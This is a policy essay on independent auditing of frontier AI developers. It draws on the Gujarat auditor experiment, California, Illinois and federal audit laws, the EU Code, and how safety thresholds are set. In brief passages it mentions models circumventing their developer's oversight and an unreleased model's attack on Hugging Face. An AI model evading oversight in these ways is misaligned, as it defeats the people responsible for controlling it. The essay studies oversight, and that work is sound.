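Companies usually choose and pay their own auditors, so an auditor who reports a serious fault may lose the client, and a reputation for lenient reports may attract new ones. Even without a bribe, this can lead an auditor to leave a doubtful test out of the scope or accept the company's explanation for a gap in the logs.

The conflict of interest is greater in frontier AI than in most industries because there are so few developers. An evaluator with three clients may not be able to afford to lose one, whereas an accounting firm with two hundred can.

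### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Some of the strongest evidence on how to reduce this conflict comes from a two-year randomised experiment involving factories in Gujarat, western India. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran it with the state's pollution regulator and reported the results in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

Since 1996 Gujarat had required its more polluting factories to submit a yearly audit. The plants in the study hired private audit firms, which measured emissions in three seasons and sent the results to the regulator. Audit teams had to renew their certification every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor could lose its certification for a false report.

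Plants could shop around for a favourable report, which auditors and plants said could cost as little as 10,000 rupees, or about $200. Plants under the existing system paid 24,000 rupees on average, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the study, cost about 40,000. At those prices, many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements they reported.

The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers moved about half of them, chosen at random, to a new system that assigned each plant an auditor by lot and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool. Staff from engineering colleges then made unannounced visits to re-check a random 20 per cent of the readings. In the second year, pay also depended on accuracy. The half of the auditors whose readings best matched the re-checks earned 52,500 rupees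 per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Under the old system, 29 per cent of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. The new system reduced that share by 23 percentage points, or 80 per cent. Average emissions also fell by 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely the readings are spread). Most of that reduction came from the dirtiest plants, probably because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for them.

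Some audit firms worked under both systems at once (15 in the second year). These firms reported more truthfully when the plant had not chosen them, which suggests that the old arrangement, rather than a few dishonest firms, caused much of the false reporting.

The researchers introduced all the changes together, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on each other. A plant could still secretly pay an auditor if there were no re-checks, and an auditor who expected re-checks would still benefit from a reputation for leniency if auditors weren't assigned at random.

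### What carries over to AI

Duflo and colleagues caution that their findings may not apply to other sectors. The lesson about pay seems most likely to apply elsewhere, since an evaluator with few clients has even more reason to please each of them. Governments could charge developers a levy and use it to pay auditors a fee that doesn't depend on their findings.

Assigning auditors by lot would be harder for frontier AI. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, and most of the plants were textile factories that needed similar measurements. An AI regulator would choose among a handful of organisations with different specialities. An expert in analysing a model's internal calculations may be a poor choice for checking how a company guards its servers. With so few candidates, a developer could also guess which ones might audit it next year and offer them all other work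 in the meantime.

Re-checks are the hardest part to copy. Two technicians who sample the same chimney should get similar readings, but two competent teams testing the same AI model may not, because one may think of a better attack. If an auditor's pay depended on matching a second team's results, both teams would have reason to run only the standard tests. A safer scheme would reward auditors for accurately reporting the tests they ran and pay them separately for finding new faults.

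The re-check would also have to test the same model as the audit. In Gujarat, half of the re-checks took place within ten days of the audit, and a developer could release a new version in that time. The developer would need to keep a copy of the audited model, with the same safeguards and tools, until the re-check was over.

The engineering colleges never competed for the audits they re-checked. Government safety institutes could re-check AI audits because they do not sell audits to developers.

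### Four ways to arrange an audit

The proposals for AI differ mainly in who chooses the auditor and who pays.

| Design | Who chooses | Who pays | Main weakness | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company-hired auditor with independence rules | Developer | Developer | Auditor may fear losing the client | Financial audits in the United States |
| Licensed private verifier | Developer, from an approved list | Developer | Verifiers may compete by being lenient | A bill before the US Congress |
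| Auditor assigned by a regulator | Regulator, perhaps by lot | Central pool | Too few suitable auditors | The Gujarat experiment |
| Direct government inspection | Government | Taxpayers or a levy | Difficulty recruiting experts | Gujarat's own plant inspections |

Independence rules are the easiest to introduce because companies can keep their existing auditors. Such rules can forbid an auditor to own shares in a client or to take a job there during the audit. But the auditor still wants the client to hire it again next year, and Gujarat's old audit rules show that certification and rotation may achieve little under those conditions.

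Government inspection removes the commercial conflict of interest, but it can fail in other ways. Gujarat's High Court introduced private audits because people thought government inspections were not working. A government that inspects AI companies also has to compete for staff with those companies, which can pay far more, and its inspectors may come under political pressure to spare a successful national company.

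Governments could combine these designs by having private auditors do most of the work and public inspectors repeat a sample of it. This would need fewer government experts than full inspection, and auditors would know that someone might check their results.

### Supervising the auditors

In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) supervises the firms that audit listed companies. Congress created it as a private nonprofit corporation in 2002, after the Enron accounting scandal. The PCAOB decides which firms may do these audits, investigates misconduct and imposes fines. Its inspectors visit the largest firms every year and smaller ones at least every three years. They select some of a firm's past audits and read the working papers to see whether the evidence supported the auditor's opinion.

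A committee of the company's board, not the PCAOB, still hires the auditor, and the company pays. Three former heads of the US financial markets regulator had asked for a rule forcing companies to change auditors regularly, but it did not become law. Duflo and colleagues wrote in 2013 that they knew of no reform anywhere that had fundamentally changed outside auditors' incentives.

A similar supervisor for AI could catch an auditor who skipped work or gave in to pressure. It could check the auditor's files to see whether the auditor had confirmed which model it was testing, or had dropped a finding after the company complained. It would be less useful against an auditor who completed every planned test but had planned too few, because frontier AI does not yet have detailed professional standards like those PCAOB inspectors use to judge an audit. The supervisor would also see some of the developers'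 secrets, because the audit files would contain them.

### From regulatory markets to licensed verifiers

Under several American bills, governments would license private organisations to check AI systems. The idea grew out of "regulatory markets", a proposal by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. They first published it in 2019 and developed it in *Regulatory Markets* (2023).

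In a regulatory market, the government sets a target, such as a maximum rate of accidents. It then licenses private regulators, which compete to find the best ways of meeting that target. Each AI company must buy the services of one of them, and the government withdraws the licence of any regulator that fails to meet the target. Hadfield and Clark argue that governments lack the technical knowledge to write detailed rules for AI, while self-regulation leaves companies unaccountable to the public. Private regulators would have a commercial reason to invest in better methods.

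Developers would also have a commercial reason to pick the most lenient verifier, so the system depends on the government noticing poor results. This is feasible for frequent harms. If one verifier's clients cause twice as many medical errors as other verifiers' clients, officials can see the difference within a year or two. But a verifier could do careless work on catastrophic risks for a decade without a catastrophe, and its record would look the same as a careful competitor's. For these risks, officials would have to judge the verifier's methods, which requires much of the expertise the proposal was meant to make unnecessary.

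### California's two laws

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two laws on auditors on 9 September 2026. Fathom, a group that campaigns for licensed verifiers, was behind the first, SB 813, according to the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026). Earlier versions would have created a state commission on AI standards and safety, but the final law gives that commission's work to the existing Government Operations Agency.

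The agency has until January 2028 to decide how an auditor can qualify as an "independent verification organization", or IVO, and when it should lose that status. The law, as reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), lets an IVO charge the company it assesses reasonable market rates, as long as the payment does not depend on the result. This stops a company from paying more for a favorable report, but the company can still hire a different IVO next time if it dislikes the result.

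SB 813 does not require any developer to use an IVO. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from the office of the law's author, state senator Jerry McNerney, describes the framework as voluntary. The law could help a customer or an insurer find a competent auditor, but a developer with something to hide can decline an audit.

The second law, AB 1405, regulates auditors more directly. From January 2029, only auditors on a public register may sell or conduct the AI audits it covers, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). People will be able to report misconduct to the agency, which can investigate, remove an auditor from the register and refer the case to the state attorney general. Auditors may not retaliate against whistleblowing employees. Licensed accountants can be exempt from some requirements, in which case their own professional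 board investigates complaints.

Legislators weakened one of the independence rules before the law passed. An earlier version barred auditors from taking a job with a client for 12 months after an audit, and from auditing a company that had employed them in the previous 12 months. The final law forbids them to seek or accept a job with the client while they are taking part in the audit. It also bars anyone with a financial, business or employment tie that could reasonably be expected to impair their independence. That may cover some recent employees, but it is more open to dispute than a fixed 12-month limit.

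The agency estimated that an earlier version of the register would cost $5 million to $10 million a year (California Senate Committee on Appropriations, *AB 1405*, 2025). Registration fees will cover at least part of the cost of running the register.

### Virginia and Congress

A bill in the Virginia General Assembly came much closer to a regulatory market. *Senate Bill No. 384* (2026), as introduced in January, would have required a state licence for every IVO. Applicants would have had to define an acceptable level of risk, propose a way to measure it and set a target. If the state's technology agency found the plan adequate for only some risks, the licence would have covered only those. Hadfield and Clark wanted governments to set the goals, but this bill would have let the verifiers propose them and the government refuse them.

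None of this became law. The final act, the Virginia General Assembly's *Chapter 426*, only orders a legislative commission to study whether such a system would be feasible and to report by 1 November 2026. Fathom (2026) welcomed it as the first state law to advance the idea. It passed the two chambers by 84 votes to 14 and 40 to 0, but those margins show support for a study, which places no requirements on AI companies. A bill in the Ohio General Assembly would have the attorney general license the verifiers.

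The most demanding version is in the Great American AI Act, a draft that Republican congressman Jay Obernolte and Democratic congresswoman Lori Trahan released in June 2026. Developers with more than $500 million in revenue would have to hire a verifier licensed by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing body. The verifier would check whether the developer followed the law and its own safety framework, and whether that framework was good enough to limit catastrophic risks. CAISI could revoke a licence if a verifier lost its independence or its methods became obsolete, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Obernolte's office.

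Audits would take place twice a year, and CAISI could request extra ones. The verifiers would report to CAISI and could refer violations to federal or state attorneys general. They would have to make a referral if they found an imminent catastrophic risk (DLA Piper, *Unpacking the Great American AI Act*, 2026). The sponsors prefer private verifiers because they consider them "inherently more agile than a federal regulator" (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026).

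A developer could not hide a bad report that had already gone to CAISI. But Gujarat's auditors also sent their reports to the regulator, and many were false. Under the draft, the developer would still choose its own verifier, an arrangement that the experiment removed. The extra audits could serve as re-checks if CAISI had a different verifier do them.

Obernolte and Trahan have since split the draft into separate bills. The audit provisions went into the FRONTIER Act, introduced on 23 July (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). In mid-September it was still with the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and thought the package could be ready for a full House vote in December (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The draft's most contested provision would override state laws on how companies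 develop AI models, including the Illinois law, which requires audits and has its own rule on auditor independence.

### Liability when an audit is wrong

If an auditor overlooks an obvious fault in a model, and the model shuts down a hospital's computers after the developer releases it, the hospital may want to sue both the auditor and the developer.

The threat of a lawsuit gives auditors a reason to be careful even when nobody is supervising them. But the damages could be far larger than an auditor can pay. In a hypothetical case where an auditor earned $500,000 and a shutdown cost $2 billion, the loss would be 4,000 times the fee. Few insurers would cover that, and a small nonprofit might stop auditing the most dangerous models.

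The draft Great American AI Act would protect auditors from claims for losses caused by a model they had audited. The sponsors' summary mentions no exception for careless work, so CAISI's power to revoke licences would be the main restraint. This protection would keep small organisations in the market, but it would also remove the threat of lawsuits, a check that does not rely on a regulator's attention. A narrower rule could protect auditors who followed accepted methods while leaving them liable for gross negligence, perhaps up to a fixed multiple of their fee.

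Virginia's original bill was harsher. A verifier would have lost its licence if a model it had approved caused material harm of the kind the verifier was supposed to prevent, even if it had not been careless. The state could have given it a chance to correct the problem first. This rule encourages verifiers to be careful, but it also punishes them for bad luck and makes it risky for them to audit the most capable models, where a good audit matters most.

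Another dispute is whether passing an audit should protect a developer from lawsuits. An early version of SB 813 might have given developers of certified models some protection in civil cases, according to LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB813*. Such protection gives companies a reason to volunteer for audits, but it also makes a clean report much more valuable, which increases the temptation to look for a lenient auditor. People harmed by a certified model could also lose their claim because of an audit they had no part in.

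The final version of SB 813 makes an audit "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit. In the hospital's case, the developer could show the court its clean audit report. The hospital could reply that the auditor had never tested the model with internet access, and the court would decide how much weight to give the report. This gives developers a modest reason to pay for a thorough audit, since a superficial one is easier to discredit.

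The federal draft would not shield developers from ordinary claims for damages either, because it preserves existing common law remedies. Under it, the hospital could sue the developer but not the verifier.

### How many qualified auditors there are

There is no official count of the people who could audit a frontier developer. California's register will list auditors publicly from 2029, but it may include many who check simpler systems and have never tested a frontier model.

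The few known examples suggest that the pool of auditors is small. METR's team at Anthropic had only six members, and METR has also agreed to work with OpenAI. A rule against working for two competing developers at once would protect their secrets, but if it applied to whole organisations, METR would have to stop working with one of the two companies.

Audits would not require a large number of people. If, to use invented figures again, ten developers each had two audits a year, and each audit occupied eight people for three months, the work would keep about forty people busy full time. Re-checks would require more people, who could not come from the organisation under review. Recruiting auditors would be difficult because the work calls for experts in cybersecurity, biology and machine learning, many of whom work for the developers or could earn more there. Strict independence rules would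 shrink the pool further by excluding people who had recently left a developer.

Large consulting and accounting firms could add staff quickly, as Accenture has begun to do at Anthropic. Their employees know how to check records and interview managers, but the firms would need specialists to test a model's safeguards by attacking them.

Firms will train specialist auditors only if they expect steady work. SB 813 does not guarantee that work, because its audits are voluntary. The federal draft would create demand immediately, but its audit requirement would expire after three years unless Congress renewed it.

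## Audit duties in current law

On 6 July 2026, Illinois governor JB Pritzker signed a frontier AI law, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315). It made Illinois the first US state to require third-party audits of AI models, according to DLA Piper (2026). The state's House of Representatives passed the bill unanimously and OpenAI endorsed it, according to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems*. Anthropic also supported it and sent representatives to the signing, according to WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026).

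The auditors will check whether a developer follows the Act and its own published policy, so a developer can pass without showing that its models are safe.

### Which developers need an auditor

Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, only a "large frontier developer" needs an auditor. This is a company that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations and that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Further training of an existing model counts towards the 10²⁶. A company below the revenue threshold that trains such a model must still publish basic facts about it and report serious incidents.

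On Mondaq's reading, the Act covers any company whose models people in Illinois can use, so a developer could not avoid it by leaving the state. Few models currently exceed the compute threshold, but analysts expect about 30 to do so by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

Most of the Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the duties to publish a safety framework and hire an auditor start a year later, according to Wilson Sonsini. A company that qualifies after the audit duty starts has 90 days before it applies to them. Developers must hire an auditor every year, but the Act sets no deadline for finishing the audit, so the first reports may not appear until late 2028 or 2029.

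### What the developer has to promise

The framework must explain how the developer manages "catastrophic risk". The Act defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The harm must result from the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

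The Act lists ten topics for the framework, including the capability thresholds the developer uses, the safeguards it applies when a model reaches them, the protection of unreleased weights, and the response to incidents. The developer must also address the risks of using its models internally, including the risk that a model circumvents the company's oversight. This requirement would cover unreleased models like the main one in the attack on Hugging Face.

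However, the developer only has to describe how it "approaches" each topic. The Act sets no threshold of its own, names no test and requires no particular safeguard.

### The auditor's independence and access

In Illinois, the developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the findings. The auditor must be competent and have experience employing or contracting specialists in frontier model safety. The state does not license these auditors, make developers change them regularly, or stop an auditor from taking a job with a client after the audit. An auditor who fears losing the client therefore has much the same reason to be lenient as the auditors in Gujarat had.

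The Act gives the auditor "all materials reasonably necessary" for the work, including unredacted versions of whatever the developer has published under the Act. The developer can protect its secrets by making the auditor read the materials on its premises and by restricting copying and note-taking.

The Act does not expressly mention access to the model, its weights or the developer's staff. If a developer promises in its framework to filter out requests for help with cyberattacks, an auditor could argue that checking the promise requires trying to get past the filter. The developer might reply that its own test records are enough. Their contract will probably settle such questions, and the developer can negotiate with several auditors before choosing one.

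### What the report contains and who reads it

The auditor must report whether the developer has "substantially complied", describe and explain any material deviations, and recommend any applicable improvements. The report must also assess the company's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible for them have real authority. The lead auditor must sign the report, which must name the people who did the audit, disclose their conflicts of interest, and explain their methods and the kinds of information they reviewed.

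Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It sends the redacted copy to the state's attorney general and to the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security. The developer may remove whatever is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe the kind of information it removed and why, as far as secrecy allows.

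State officials can ask to see the report, but the developer may redact their copy on the same grounds. The Act gives officials no clear right to demand an unredacted report, although legislators evidently expected them to obtain some, because another clause exempts any they hold from public records requests. The developer must keep the full version for as long as the model is in use and for five years afterwards.

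### The penalties

Only the attorney general can sue for violations. According to the text on the Illinois General Assembly's website, a developer that skips the audit, breaks its own framework, or fails to publish a required document faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. For the smallest company the audit duty covers, $1 million is about 0.2 per cent of annual revenue, and it is roughly what Brundage and colleagues estimated a moderately thorough audit would cost. The fine alone would therefore do little to deter a large company from skipping its first audit, though bad publicity might.

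Members of the public cannot sue under the Act, and it sets no penalty for a careless auditor. It also does not let officials stop a release because of an audit's findings.

### What the auditor judges

By law, the auditor assesses whether the developer has complied with "the requirements of this Section", the section on frameworks and disclosure. Those requirements include the developer's duty to follow its own framework. AP's *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* likewise described the auditor's task as reviewing whether developers comply with their own policies.

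An auditor would examine how the company responds to incidents, because the framework has to cover that. But the deadlines for reporting serious incidents to the state are in a different section, so the auditor would not necessarily check whether the company had met the 72-hour deadline.

The audited section also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they are reasonable and made in good faith. This lets the auditor compare a company's public statements with its records. In the earlier example of a company that ran a test six times and published the best result, an auditor could report a violation if the result misled people about a catastrophic risk.

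### Three other approaches

Other governments and the White House have given outside examiners different tasks.

| Regime | Outside examination | What the outsider judges | Who gets the findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois Act | Compulsory every year from 2028 | Whether the developer follows the rules and its own framework | State officials and the public, with redactions |
| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | Optional | Whatever the developer asks | The public learns how far outsiders were involved |
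| EU Code of Practice | A commitment by companies that sign, with exemptions | How dangerous the model is | The EU's AI Office |
| White House accord | A promise without legal force | Whether the company's controls work as intended | A committee of the company's board |

California enacted SB 53 in September 2025, and New York enacted the RAISE Act that December, effective 1 January 2027. Both laws require large developers to publish safety frameworks, release reports on new models and report serious incidents. Illinois copied most of these requirements, but its audit duty has "no analog in California or New York law", according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* also finds no annual audit duty in New York. WTOP News reported that New York requires a single audit, but none of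 the ten section headings in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026) refers to one.

These disclosure laws require a developer to report how much outside help it had in assessing a new model's risks, but it can report that there was none. Whistleblowers who report violations have legal protection. Otherwise, officials depend largely on what the company publishes.

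The European Union's AI Act focuses more on the model. Its strictest rules for general-purpose AI start at 10²⁵ training operations, a tenth of the American figure, so they cover more models. The Act requires developers to evaluate these models but does not require outside evaluators. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) therefore groups parts of the Act with the California and New York laws, which rely on developers' own assessments.

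The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories commit to having qualified independent evaluators test their most capable models, in addition to running their own tests. They must consider risks including cyberattacks, loss of control, large-scale manipulation, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

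The Code exempts a signatory from using outside evaluators for a particular risk in two cases. The first is when the new model is at least as safe in that respect as an earlier model that has been through a full assessment. The second is when the signatory cannot find a qualified evaluator despite an early search, such as a public call lasting 20 working days. In the second case, it must take the extra uncertainty into account when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

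Both exemptions have practical reasons. Repeating every test on a slightly altered model would waste the time of scarce experts, and a company may find no evaluators available to hire. But the developer makes the initial judgement that two models are similar, and an outsider might have caught a subtle change that the developer missed. The shortage of evaluators could also make the second exemption common.

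The six companies that signed the one-page White House accord of 29 September 2026 agreed to bring in an outside auditor or evaluator, monitor their models, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, and have an independent board committee oversee the results, according to Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs*.

The outside assessor checks whether the company's controls "are operating as intended", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*. Business Standard's *US AI accord* noted that the accord does not appoint a common auditor or prescribe a test method. The companies promised to meet regularly to develop standards, and the text says it may make sense to turn the four steps into law later.

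### A weak framework, followed perfectly

Suppose that a developer promises to add safeguards only when a model can break into forty of the fifty practice networks from the earlier example. Its framework covers all ten Illinois topics, and its staff follow every step. The newest model breaks into seven networks, so the company records the result and releases the model without further protection. (The figures are invented.)

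An Illinois auditor would probably find that the company had complied. If the report mentioned the threshold of forty, readers could see how lax it was, but the developer might redact the number on security grounds. The auditor could object if the company had also claimed that the model posed no serious cyber risk, since that claim might be misleading. Otherwise, the auditor would have little basis for an adverse finding.

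In California or New York, researchers could read the published framework and criticise the threshold, but they would have to trust the company's account of whether it followed the framework. This company did follow it, so the Illinois audit would add little. An audit would be much more useful if a company promised to act at two networks and then ignored a result of seven.

Outside evaluators working under the EU Code would have the best chance of exposing the danger, because they would test the model themselves. They might find that it could break into more than seven networks. Signatories also give the EU's AI Office their framework and a report on each model, so officials could challenge the threshold. The EU can fine developers that break its rules. But if one of the exemptions applied, the AI Office might have to rely on the company's own tests.

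An evaluator under the White House accord could truthfully report that the controls were operating as intended, because the company never intended them to start below forty. The board committee would receive the report, and the accord would not require the company to show it to anyone else.

The Illinois penalties may encourage weak frameworks. A company that promises less has fewer promises to break, so its lawyers may advise it to set a high threshold and describe its safeguards vaguely. The law discourages companies from weakening an existing framework by requiring a developer that makes a material change to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. A company that raised its threshold from two networks to forty would have to explain the change publicly, but a new company could start at forty without having to explain why.

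Legislators could ask auditors to judge whether the framework is good enough, as the draft Great American AI Act would have done. But TechNet, a technology industry group, has already complained that Illinois would make private auditors reach "highly subjective determinations", according to WTOP News. That objection is partly valid even for a compliance audit, since an auditor has to decide which deviations are material. It would be much stronger if each auditor had to decide how many networks were too many. One auditor might accept five and another none, and developers would have a reason to hire the more lenient one.

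### Whether federal law will override Illinois

Federal law can override, or pre-empt, state law, but by the beginning of December 2026 Congress had not used this power against state AI safety laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The main attempts at pre-emption since then have been an executive order, a White House policy framework and a proposed Federal Trade Commission statement. None of these is a statute, as Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) pointed out.

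The executive order, signed in December 2025, created a task force in the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. It also threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states with "onerous" AI laws. The department sued over Colorado's law, but Colorado replaced it before a court ruled. The administration can also apply political pressure. In February 2026 the White House wrote to the majority leader of the Utah Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to a bill requiring developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. The bill then died in that chamber, as Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reported, but Illinois still passed its own law.

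The FRONTIER Act, the House bill that took over the audit provisions of the Great American AI Act, is a more serious threat to the Illinois audits. As introduced in July, it would bar states from placing new substantive obligations on AI developers in three areas, including third-party auditing.

On 19 November one of its sponsors, Lori Trahan, published an outline that would instead make the federal rules a minimum, so they would override only weaker state laws. The new version would also add audit requirements for AI systems that help build new models with little human involvement, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Jay Obernolte, the Republican who introduced the bill with her, had not agreed to the changes, and she had not released the full text.

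Trahan's party, the Democrats, won the November elections and will control both chambers from January 2027. But most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, where the Democrats will have 56 seats, and Trump could veto any bill that passes.

Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade group, argued on 1 December that inconsistent state rules are especially costly for small businesses (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). This is a weak argument against the Illinois audits, which apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue. On the same panel, Republican Utah legislator Doug Fiefia objected to a proposed three-year limit on state rules because "three years is a lifetime in AI".

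The Illinois Act lets developers comply by following federal rules instead, if state officials designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document that requires equivalent or stricter audits and incident reports. Breaking those federal rules would also violate the Illinois Act. The White House accord could not be designated because it does not require anything.

In September, Kwame Raoul, the attorney general who will enforce the Illinois Act, and 25 other attorneys general called for federal oversight of safety testing, "backed by consistent performance benchmarks" (Illinois Attorney General, *Attorney General Raoul Calls on Congress to Protect Americans*, 2026). They also asked Congress to preserve the states' power to oversee the industry. With such benchmarks, an auditor could compare a developer's threshold of forty networks with a limit the developer had not chosen.

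## How safety benchmarks are set and where they fail

A government that wanted to replace the lax threshold of forty networks with its own limit would first have to decide what to measure. It could limit the computing power that goes into a model, the model's dangerous abilities, or the harm people expect it to cause. Computing power is the easiest of these to measure but the poorest guide to danger. The public cares about expected harm, but nobody can yet estimate it well.

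### Compute, capability and risk thresholds

| Limit | Example | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | 10²⁵ training operations in the EU, 10²⁶ in Illinois | Developers can estimate it before training | Only loosely related to danger |
| Capability threshold | A model that can replace a scarce weapons expert | Closer to the danger, and testers can look for it | Ignores who will use the model and how well others have prepared |
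| Risk threshold | At most a one-in-a-million chance of death per person per year | Limits the harm itself | Estimates for AI are unreliable |

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) lists the practical strengths of compute thresholds. Fairly authoritative methods exist for measuring compute, developers can estimate it before they build a model, and data centre operators may be able to confirm the figure. But Ansari notes that, in practice, regulators still rely on developers' own reports.

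A fixed compute threshold also goes out of date quickly. According to Ansari, the compute used to train frontier models has doubled about every six months, which means a tenfold increase in roughly 20 months. A threshold that covers only the leading models today will soon cover many ordinary ones, and as training methods improve, some dangerous models will fall below it. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) points out that the European Commission can at least revise the EU's threshold without full parliamentary approval.

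Developers can also build a highly capable model without crossing a limit on training compute. They can fine-tune a smaller model, reuse parts of existing ones, enlarge an old one, or let the finished model use far more computing power for each answer. *Beyond Training* (2026), which takes this list from earlier work by Pistillo and Villalobos, concludes that compute thresholds are useful for a first screening but do not govern what happens after training. The Illinois law partly addresses this by counting further training towards its limit.

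The treaty proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared also disagree about where monitoring should start. The proposal with the lowest ban threshold, 10²⁴ operations, would require a licence or monitoring from 10²², while two with a ban threshold of 10²⁷ would start only at 10²⁵. The first proposal would therefore prohibit some models that the other two would not even monitor. Four of the eight proposals give no figure.

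Capability thresholds are tied more directly to the danger. A model that helps a chemist design medicines may also help a poisoner design toxins, and testers can look for that ability. But the harm also depends on how many people want to misuse the model, whether they can access it, and how well society has prepared. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) found that companies mostly asked whether an ability could lead to a catastrophe and paid less attention to how likely that was.

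A risk threshold combines the likelihood of a harm with its severity. The simplest way is to multiply them, so that a one-in-a-thousand chance of an accident that kills 1,000 people counts as one expected death. Many regulators also set separate limits for accidents of different sizes, because under multiplication alone, that risk would count as no worse than the certain death of one person.

Other industries have used risk thresholds for decades. Under US aviation rules, a fault that would prevent an aircraft from flying and landing safely should have a probability of at most one in a billion per flight-hour. British nuclear regulators consider a risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant per year, and broadly acceptable below one in a million. Between such limits, many industries require operators to keep reducing the risk until further measures would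 cost grossly more than they are worth.

AI regulators could copy one of these figures, but it is unclear which. The acceptable yearly probability of an accident that kills 1,000 people varies by a factor of 100,000 across industries and countries, from one in a million to one in 100 billion. AI's short history of accidents also makes probabilities hard to estimate, and companies have an incentive to estimate them low.

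Koessler and colleagues therefore propose a different use for each type of threshold. Compute thresholds would identify the models that need scrutiny, and capability thresholds would trigger extra safeguards. Risk thresholds would help regulators and companies decide where to set the capability thresholds, but would not be the sole basis for that decision until risk estimates improve.

### From a feared harm to a pass mark

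To derive a capability threshold from a risk threshold, Koessler and colleagues suggest deciding how much risk is acceptable, mapping the ways in which a model could cause the harm, and finding the level of ability at which the risk would become too high. The fifty practice networks can serve as an example. (All the figures are invented.)

A government fears that criminals will use a new AI model to shut down a hospital's computers, and decides to accept at most one additional shutdown every ten years. Its analysts expect five attacks a year by criminals who could not have attempted one without the model, and they think half of all successful break-ins would end in a shutdown. If 4 per cent of these attacks succeed in breaking in, the model will cause 5 × 0.04 × 0.5 = 0.1 shutdowns a year, or one every ten years. On a benchmark of fifty test networks, the limit is therefore two break-ins.

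Any step in this calculation could be wrong. If criminals attempt fifty attacks a year instead of five, a model that barely passes will cause a shutdown every year. The practice networks may be easier or harder to enter than a real hospital's, and criminals may be more patient than the testers. The government therefore needs a safety margin, such as a limit of one network or none. A wider margin will hold back more models that would have stayed within the accepted risk. Setting the margin is as much a political choice as a technical one, because it depends on whether holding back those models seems worse than approving one that exceeds the accepted risk.

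The analysts also have to decide what to compare the new model with. If criminals can already use a rival's equally capable model, the new one adds little risk. But Koessler and colleagues warn that if every company reasoned this way, each could behave recklessly because it expected its competitors to do the same.

### Anthropic's CB-1 and CB-2

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* relies largely on capability thresholds, two of which concern chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical education, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use known weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. It reaches CB-2 if it can replace the experts whose scarcity is now the main barrier to developing new weapons of this kind.

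Anthropic ran five automated tests on Claude Opus 5, which it released in July. The table gives the marks and results from the model's *System Card* (2026).

| Test | Level | Mark | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two long virology tasks | CB-1 | Above 0.80 | 0.802 and 0.872 |
| Virology questions with images | CB-1 | 0.221, the experts' average | 0.59 |
| Getting past the screening of DNA orders | CB-1 | Success for all 10 pathogens ("low concern") | 7 of 10 |
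| Predicting and designing RNA sequences | CB-2 | Better than three-quarters of 57 human participants | Exceeded |
| Predicting which virus shells will assemble | CB-2 | Better than a specialised protein model | Exceeded |

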